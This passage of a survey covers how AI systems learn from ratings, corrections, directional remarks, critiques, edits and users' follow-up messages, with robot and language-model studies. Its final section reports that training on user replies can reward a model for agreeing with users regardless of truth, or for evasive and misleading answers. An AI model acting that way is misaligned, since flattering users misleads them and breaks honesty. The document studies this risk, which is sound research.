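Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best policies and coped best with noise, though demonstrations did better for the swimming body. These results may not hold when people give the feedback. About 500,000 steps were split into 10,000 groups, so each description gave the average true reward of roughly 50 similar steps, and a person would find it hard to put a number on such a group.

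When the study used fewer labels, results worsened less for comparisons than for ratings and descriptions. But the program had used all 10,000 labels to set the rating scale and the groups, so this was only a rough test.

Averaging the rewards predicted from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind for one running body, but did no better than the average single kind for a walking one. In preliminary tests of pairs, every pair that didn't include corrections did better than either kind alone.

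In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) got better results from small numbers of ratings. Their method, R4, takes one clip from each rating class and trains the reward model to put the clips in the right order. They compared it with three methods that use comparisons and an earlier one that uses ratings, giving each the same number of simulated labels. R4 learned faster than all four methods on three of the six tasks and reached higher final rewards on four of the six. How well a learner does with few ratings therefore depends heavily on the algorithm. Giving each method the same number of labels also favours comparisons, since the teacher has to watch two clips for each comparison but only one for each rating.

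Kharyal and colleagues also asked eight people for 100 ratings per task. The raters chose to use between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar total rewards. Even so, R4 did only slightly worse with their ratings than with simulated ones.

### Corrections and approval from people

Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, compared corrections with approval from human teachers. Ten people taught a simulated robot arm to close a microwave, press a button, lift the lid off a saucepan and unplug a charger. The robot started with 10 demonstrations and then practised for 100 episodes under one of four methods:

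- With approval only, people marked stretches of behaviour as good or bad, and the program imitated the good ones.
- With HG-DAgger, people corrected the robot with a remote control, and the program imitated only the corrected steps.
- With Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), the program also imitated the steps that people left alone.
- With CEILing (Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning), people could also mark uncorrected steps as bad, and the program ignored those.

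CEILing trains the policy π by minimising −q log π(a | s), where q is 1 for a good step, 0 for a bad one and α for a corrected one. The program sets α to the ratio of uncorrected to corrected steps. If people correct a fifth of the steps, α is 4, so the corrected steps have the same total weight as the uncorrected steps would have if all of them were good.

| Method | Average success over the four tasks | Average training time |
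|---|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations only | 38% | – |
| Approval only | 49% | 25 minutes |
| HG-DAgger | 74% | 21 minutes |
| IWR | 87% | 19 minutes |
| CEILing | 94% | 19 minutes |
| 100 demonstrations | 75% | – |

Corrections led to much better results than approval, and in less time. This was partly because the program could use approval only to select among actions the robot already took. On most tasks the robot initially failed at least 70 percent of the time, so the program had few good actions to select from. The exception was closing the microwave, which the robot could already do in 78 percent of attempts. On that task, approval led to 81 percent success, while HG-DAgger, which learns from corrections, led to 71 percent.

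People gave HG-DAgger and IWR the same kind of feedback, but IWR assumed they approved whenever they didn't intervene, and it scored 13 points higher. Only three people taught each method on each task, so smaller differences may not mean much.

### Corrections to get close, scores to finish

Celemin and colleagues had already found that rough directions can be more useful than extra demonstrations. Five people taught a simulated arm to write six letters, starting with five demonstrations of each. Five more demonstrations reduced the remaining error by about 40 percent. When people instead watched the arm write five times and pressed keys to shift its path, the error fell by 80 percent. On a real arm, the error fell by 31 percent with extra demonstrations and 84 percent with key presses.

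In CueLearner's navigation task, demonstrations needed fewer labels than directions, but a planner supplied the demonstrations. When people demonstrate handwriting, their samples are imperfect and collecting more may repeat the same faults, though they can still see when a stroke is in the wrong place.

Celemin and colleagues then combined COACH's corrections with policy search, a form of reinforcement learning that varies a policy at random, scores each attempt and shifts the policy towards the variations that scored well. When a person corrects an attempt, the corrections replace the random variation for that attempt. The score still determines how much the attempt counts, which limits the harm from bad advice.

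The experiments used simulated arms whose tip had to pass through a given point at a given moment. The table shows how many attempts it took to reduce the initial cost by 95 percent.

| Joints | Policy search alone | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 210 | About 50 |
| 10 | About 330 | About 30 |
| 50 | More than 500 | About 25 |

As the theory predicts, learning from scores alone took longer with more joints. Corrections avoided this because people always corrected the tip of the arm in two dimensions, and the program worked out how to move the joints. People gave fewer than two corrections per attempt, so even the arm with 50 joints needed fewer than 50 key presses to reach the 95 percent mark. But with two joints, policy search alone overtook the combination after about 280 attempts, possibly because the program sometimes couldn't find joint angles that matched a correction.

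On a real robot arm playing ball-in-a-cup, corrections alone led to a catch after about 10 attempts, policy search alone after 60 and the two combined after 15. With corrections alone, progress stopped after about 25 attempts because the two teachers, one of them an author of the study, could no longer see what to improve. The combination kept improving until about the 70th attempt and ended up best, mostly because of the score. With a smaller cup, an off-centre ball hit the rim, so the teachers could see the error and kept correcting for longer.

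Recent methods also use rewards to judge corrections. *ROVE* (2026) notes that people who take over a humanoid robot often hesitate or make mistakes, so it trains a model to estimate the value of actions and imitates mainly the good ones. *BEE* (2026) estimates how reliable a correction is for each component of the action, since a person might steer a gripper carefully from side to side while paying little attention to its height.

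Mixing the two signals can also mislead the learner. *ReF-HIL* (2026) points out that if a person rescues a failing attempt, the eventual success can lead the learner to assign high value to the robot's earlier mistakes.

### What a label costs

A key press and a full demonstration each count as one label, but they take different amounts of effort. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists time and mental effort as other ways to measure the work of giving feedback. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people took about 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 seconds per comparison. Schiavi and colleagues took just under 5 seconds per direction.

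These times suggest that directions would keep much of their advantage in the navigation task. If a score of "right" or "wrong" takes 4.3 seconds, 5,000 scores would take about six hours, compared with 40 minutes for 500 directions. Even if people gave scores twice as fast, they would need three hours.

The comparison with demonstrations is closer. One demonstration in that task was worth 3.5 to 10 directions. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) assumes that a demonstration takes as much effort as 2.5 comparisons for an experienced teacher and 10 for a novice. If a direction takes the same effort as a comparison, the experienced teacher should demonstrate and the novice should usually give directions. These effort ratios are assumptions, though, and they refer to teaching a whole skill.

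The kind of feedback also affects how much effort people spend giving it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who guided a robot by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, while a separate group who answered comparisons rated it at 3.8. The study found no evidence that comparisons took more mental effort. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons found in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* that mental effort and ease of use differ significantly between types of feedback, and they warn that both can affect the quality of people's answers.

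Much of the time needed for a correction is spent watching for a mistake. In *VR-DAgger* (2026), people who watched whole runs in virtual reality needed 17 to 21 seconds for each run they corrected. When the program showed them only two-second clips of moments where the policy was uncertain, they needed 10 to 13 seconds. A full demonstration was still 0.7 to 2.3 seconds faster.

An experiment can account for all this by giving each kind of feedback the same amount of time instead of the same number of labels. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this for two ways of collecting comparisons, with ten experts spending 21 minutes on each. Seven got a better policy by comparing groups of clips than by comparing pairs, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

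Experiments with simulated teachers can't show how many labels people would need to give either, because simulated teachers also differ from people in when they respond. The simulated teacher that Li and colleagues used to test CLIC gave a correction whenever the robot's action was too far from its own. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real corrections and found that people step in when the robot stops making progress. A robot that is slightly wrong but still making progress would therefore get many labels from the simulated teacher and perhaps none from a person.

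## Directions and scores in words, for language models

People often tell a language model that its answer is too long, too formal or wrong, but they seldom give a robot arm a direction in numbers. For a language model, the action is the text it writes, and the policy gives the probability of each possible text given the prompt.

"Further back" means the same thing on any desk, but removing a joke, the contractions or the first paragraph could each make an email "more formal". Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, point out that there may be no predefined distance between texts. At best, people judge the size of a change by its meaning, and at worst the measure is arbitrary. Counting changed words doesn't measure the change in meaning, because adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can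 change every word and keep it. The learner therefore has to interpret a direction before following it, and decide how far to go.

A prompt also usually has many good answers. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maths question with millions of valid solutions, all written differently. A teacher's solution is just one of them, like one of the two spots beside the lamp.

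### "Too hot" and "the wrong temperature"

Nie and colleagues use a cup of coffee to explain how much a learner can get from a remark. "This coffee is too hot for me" is directional feedback, because the learner can tell that the next cup should be cooler, but not by how much. A complaint that the temperature isn't right is non-directional. The learner knows the problem is temperature rather than sweetness, acidity, roast or cream, but not whether the next cup should be hotter or cooler. A learner given only a rating of four out of ten can't even tell that temperature is the problem.

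Suppose the right temperature is a whole number of degrees from 50 to 80, which gives 31 possibilities. If the drinker answers "too hot" or "too cold", the learner can halve the range with each cup and needs at most five. If the drinker says only that the temperature is wrong, each cup rules out one temperature. The table also covers a drinker who cares about sweetness and strength, with 31 levels each, and mentions one fault per cup.

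| What the drinker says | Most cups needed, temperature only | Most cups needed, three attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Which attribute is wrong, and which way | 5 | 13 |
| Which attribute is wrong | 31 | 91 |
| Only "right" or "wrong" | 31 | 29,791 |

Naming the attribute helps a great deal when there are several, but not when there is only one. A graded rating would also be much more useful than "right" or "wrong", as long as similar cups got similar ratings.

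### Four functions and some poems

In 2023, Nie and colleagues tested these distinctions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models. They asked each model to find the lowest point of a hidden function of two numbers, starting from a random point and taking at most ten steps. They chose four standard test functions (Booth, McCormick, Rosenbrock and six-hump camel) that don't have their lowest point at (0, 0), because the models tended to guess that point straight away.

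The directional feedback was based on the gradient, and the non-directional feedback named which of the two numbers to change. For example, Booth's function, (x + 2y − 7)² + (2x + y − 5)², has its lowest point at (1, 3). At (0, 0), the direction of steepest descent is (34, 38), about 23 degrees off the direction to that point. A teacher who named only the coordinate with the steeper slope would tell the model to change y.

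Without feedback, the models saw only their earlier guesses and the results. GPT-3.5 often failed to find the lowest point, while GPT-4 improved gradually. Both did better with directional feedback, and GPT-4, the stronger model, could improve more even from less informative feedback. With feedback, their final guesses were about as good as those from ordinary gradient descent with a small fixed step. GPT-4's final guesses were slightly worse than GPT-3.5's, possibly because each model chose its own step size and had only ten steps.

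The researchers also had a model study the earlier guesses and suggest changes. These suggestions worked better than no feedback but were less informative than the gradient. So a model can work out a rough direction from scores, much as a learner can estimate a slope from two ratings.

In a second experiment, one model wrote instructions for another, which had to write poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables in every line. The reward was the fraction of lines with the right syllable count. Directional feedback gave each line's count and whether to raise or lower it, so the model could work out the distance too. Non-directional feedback gave the number of faulty lines, which adds almost no information beyond the reward. The instructions improved reliably over ten rounds, partly because the program kept a new version only if it scored at least as well as the old one. The experiment compared the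 method with another method, Reflexion, so it doesn't show how much the directions contributed.

### When words identify the reward

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out when a learner can maximise a reward that it never sees. A hypothesis in their theory is a description of the task, such as "the drinker likes coffee at 65 degrees". It has to be complete enough to determine the reward for every action and the remarks the teacher would make. They assume three things:

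- The learner's set of hypotheses includes the true one, and the learner can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis.
- The learner can check a remark o about an action a against a hypothesis η. A loss ℓ(a, o, η) is 0 if they are consistent and positive, up to 1, if they are not.
- The feedback is unbiased, so that on average no hypothesis fits the teacher's remarks better than the true one.

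If the drinker calls a cup at 70 degrees too hot, the loss is 0 for the hypothesis "65 degrees" and positive for "75 degrees". The third assumption allows for random mistakes but not for consistent errors. If a drinker likes 65 degrees but habitually calls everything above 60 too hot, the remarks will fit "60 degrees" better than "65 degrees".

A drinker who says "thank you" for every cup satisfies all three assumptions and teaches the learner nothing. The remarks also have to discriminate between rewards. If η is true and η′ is another hypothesis, this means that

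(r_η(a) − r_η′(a))² ≤ C × (the average extra loss of η′ on remarks about a),

where C is a constant. Whenever two hypotheses assign different rewards to an action, remarks about that action must be able to distinguish them. Xu and colleagues prove that, by their measure of difficulty, learning from such feedback is never harder than learning from the rewards themselves.

"Too hot" doesn't meet this condition if the reward falls with distance from the drinker's preferred temperature. Someone who likes 65 degrees and someone who likes 60 would both call a 70-degree cup too hot, but they would give it different rewards. The learner can still infer from remarks about other cups that the drinker likes 65 degrees, and then work out the reward at 70, so the condition is enough for learning but not necessary.

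Feedback in words has its largest advantage when a solution has many steps. Xu and colleagues consider a problem with L steps and n options for each. Roughly, they measure difficulty by the length of the longest series of attempts in which a learner that has understood all the feedback so far could still mispredict each reward.

| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows as | With 5 steps and 10 options |
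|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | n^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | nL | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| All the right steps | A constant | 1 |

The huge gap between the first two rows depends on a score that gives no credit for a partly correct solution. If the score counted the correct steps, a learner could change one step at a time and would need fewer than 50 attempts.

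The same study turns the theory into a method, HELiX, in which a language model proposes several hypotheses that fit the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. HELiX did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than a model that simply reasoned about its next move. Both got verbal feedback, so these experiments don't test the advantage of words over rewards.

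### Testing a requirement before relying on it

Misreading a remark can rule out the right answer for good, as one wrong cut did when a robot was learning weights. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, reduce this risk with a method called TRACE. Suppose a user rejects a film and says they wanted something from the 90s. The program treats "1990s" as a proposal:

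1. It adds the proposal to the requirements it has already accepted.
2. It recommends films that satisfy all of them.
3. It drops the proposal if a reply contradicts these requirements, and accepts it after a fixed number of replies that don't.

The remark "I wanted a comedy" doesn't contradict "1990s", so it leads to a new proposal instead. If remarks reliably name missing requirements, the number of proposals to test grows with the number of true requirements divided by the chance that a remark reveals one, rather than with the number of possible requirements. With 1,000 possible requirements, three true ones and a chance of one half, that is about 6 proposals instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

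In a film recommendation task, TRACE succeeded 73 percent of the time with at most 20 recommendations and 86 percent with at most 60. Prompting methods given the same feedback reached at most 42 and 48 percent under those limits. When the researchers corrupted the named requirements, TRACE was more robust than a program that accepted each one immediately. However, they kept the detection of contradictions reliable, and a model that misreads a request may also misread a contradiction.

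### From a critique to a score for every word

HELiX and TRACE use feedback to find a better answer to the current request. Training changes the model itself, so its first answers improve even when nobody comments on them.

The usual way to train on a scalar reward is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts a question several times. In its simplest form, GRPO then gives every token (a word or part of a word) the attempt's score minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, each token in a right attempt gets 0.75 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.25, even if the token is part of a correct step. If all eight attempts fail, every token gets 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

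Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to give each token its own score. The program shows the model the question x again, together with the feedback f, and recalculates the probability of every token in the original answer. The score of the token y_t is

A_t = log π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t stands for all the tokens before it. Suppose a user wants only "yes" or "no", but the model adds an explanation and the user objects. If the objection lowers the probability of the first unwanted word from 0.5 to 0.05, that word's score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. The word "yes" keeps a score near zero. Training then moves the model's probabilities without feedback towards its probabilities with feedback.

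This method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 27.9 to 48.8 percent on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. GRPO reached 41.2 percent, and needed four times as many attempts to get there as this method did.

The feedback included error messages and failed tests, but also one of the model's own correct solutions if it had found any. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9 percent with error messages alone, 42.6 percent with correct solutions alone and 48.3 percent with both. Error messages alone did no better than GRPO's final result, though the runs may have differed in length. The method also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. It did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the smallest models tested.

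Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used a 235-billion-parameter model to criticise the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model, and trained the smaller model on the critiques in two ways. In the first, the smaller model revises its answer after the critique, and training makes good revisions more likely as first answers, weighting each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. In the second, the smaller model also learns to predict the critique of its own answer.

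The table gives the accuracy of first answers, without any critique at test time. "GRPO with critiques" lets the model revise its answers during training but rewards it only with scores.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
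| Shortest Path puzzles | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains are large on puzzles but small in mathematics, where they amount to less than one extra correct answer on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition. When the researchers replaced the critiques with "Your previous answer was correct" or "incorrect", training on revisions worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, and its critiques may have contained parts of solutions that the learner couldn't have found alone.

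### Correcting a step or replacing the solution

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares two kinds of feedback for a language model, a complete solution, which is an absolute correction, and a critique that follows the model's own steps. A larger model wrote the critique by repeating the correct steps word for word and rewriting only the wrong ones. The learner was Qwen3-1.7B, and each method's score is its average accuracy over 12 attempts per problem.

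| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Right" or "wrong", with GRPO | 19.7% |
| A complete reference solution | 30.6% |
| A step-by-step critique | 35.8% |

The reference solution lowered the scores of tokens throughout the model's answer, even when the whole answer was right, because the reference used different wording and a different approach. The critique mainly lowered the scores of tokens near the mistake, but the critic had to repeat the correct steps. When it wrote only "This step is correct", the tokens in that step again got slightly negative scores.

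These results come from only 30 test problems, and Kara and Ersoy chose the best stage of training separately for each measure. The gap between the critique and the reference solution amounts to fewer than two problems, so it is much less certain than both methods' lead over GRPO. The critic also saw the reference solution, so producing the critique required having that solution too.

### Edits that go part of the way

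A user who edits a draft shows the model a better text, but often not the best one. Suppose the owner slides the mug from (0, 0) to (0, 4) one day and from (0, 0) to (3, 0) the next, each time correcting only one coordinate. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to use such edits:

- **As a target:** The learner copies the edited version. With equal weight on both edits, the mug ends up at the average, (1.5, 2), which is 2.5 centimetres from the right spot.
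- **As a comparison:** The learner infers only that the edited version is better than the original. If errors in all directions are equally bad, the two edits leave the region where x > 1.5 and y > 2, which contains (3, 4).
- **As a cost:** The learner takes the size of the edit as a scalar cost. The owner moved the mug 4 and 3 centimetres, but the true distance was 5 both times, so a small edit may just mean that the user stopped early.

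In theory, too, copying users' edits can leave much of the gap between the model's original behaviour and the best behaviour. If users have at least a 20 percent chance of producing the best text whenever they edit, the edited texts can still retain up to 80 percent of that gap.

Misra and colleagues tested copying and comparisons with simulated users who edited summaries and emails to suit hidden preferences. Some users edited for every preference, while others edited for only a few each time. At test time, all users edited for every preference. The table gives the average size of those edits relative to the length of the model's response, so lower is better.

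| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, training a model to copy partial edits was hardly better than no training. Training on comparisons worked better with partial edits, but with full edits of summaries it did worse than no training. This may be because models trained on comparisons tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. A comparison shows which way to move but not how far, so copying may have helped by keeping the model close to real text.

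The study analysed training on the edit cost but didn't train a model that way, so it can't show whether a model learns more from edits than from a scalar reward.

Another way to keep corrections local is to ask people which passages they dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators mark passages they like or dislike and explain why. The model rewrites the disliked passages from left to right, and each rewrite provides a comparison between two nearly identical texts. Training on these comparisons worked better than training on ordinary choices between two answers or on comparisons with full rewrites.

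### What the user writes next

A user's next message often shows what was wrong with a response, so users can give feedback without editing anything. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use that message as the feedback f in the formula for A_t. They selected about 14,000 real conversations that seemed to contain feedback and trained on them.

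On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent and Qwen3-4B from 37.9 to 46.1 percent. But Qwen3-4B's score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8 percent. Training Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations instead reduced its AlpacaEval gain from 2.6 points to 1.4.

The study's baselines were the untrained model and a model trained to copy the logged answers. Copying cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9 percent. The study didn't include a model trained on a scalar reward.

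*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that a scalar reward was an important complement to users' replies, because a reply suggested how to change an answer but a score was needed to check whether the change had worked. The method rewrites an answer using the user's next message and trains the model on the result. This alone raised performance by only 2.5 points on a user-based evaluation and 3.3 on standard tests. When reward models first filtered out poor examples, the gains rose to 23.4 and 17.7 points.

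### Feedback that makes the answer worse

A correct critique doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Seq@K* (2026) found that models sometimes resubmitted the same failed program or changed parts of an answer that the feedback hadn't questioned. Other revisions dealt with every point in the feedback but broke a requirement that the earlier answer had met.

Showing a language model its mistake can make the model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models that issue commands, or calls, to software tools. After a failed call and its error message appeared in the transcript, all six became more likely to write that call again. The call's log-probability rose by 17.38 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 35 million in probability. The increase was this large because the call had usually been very unlikely beforehand. Most of the increase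 came from having the call in the transcript, not from the error message.

Hübotter and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. When they included the model's original attempt alongside the feedback, the share of new attempts that produced the same output as before rose from 10 to 30 percent, and accuracy after training fell from 48.3 to 44.5 percent. A learner can make little use of directional feedback such as "cooler" without seeing how hot the last cup was, but showing it the last attempt can make it more likely to repeat that attempt.

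The critique may also be wrong, and a model trained to follow critiques has little protection against a bad one. Training better critics is difficult. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that rewarding a critic based only on the results of another model's first and revised answers did not produce a satisfactory critic.

Replies from users carry a different risk, because users may reward a model for telling them what they want to hear. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of whichever user is replying. If that user thanks the model for agreeing and argues when it disagrees, training makes agreement more likely, whether or not the user is right. The researchers warn that replies could reward evasive or misleading answers and that their method can't by itself distinguish harmful from harmless feedback.

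They didn't measure how often this happens, but their experiments with simulated users suggest it could happen quickly. One simulated user preferred short, casual answers. After 200 interactions, the trained model's answers suited that user better than the original model's did more than 95 percent of the time.
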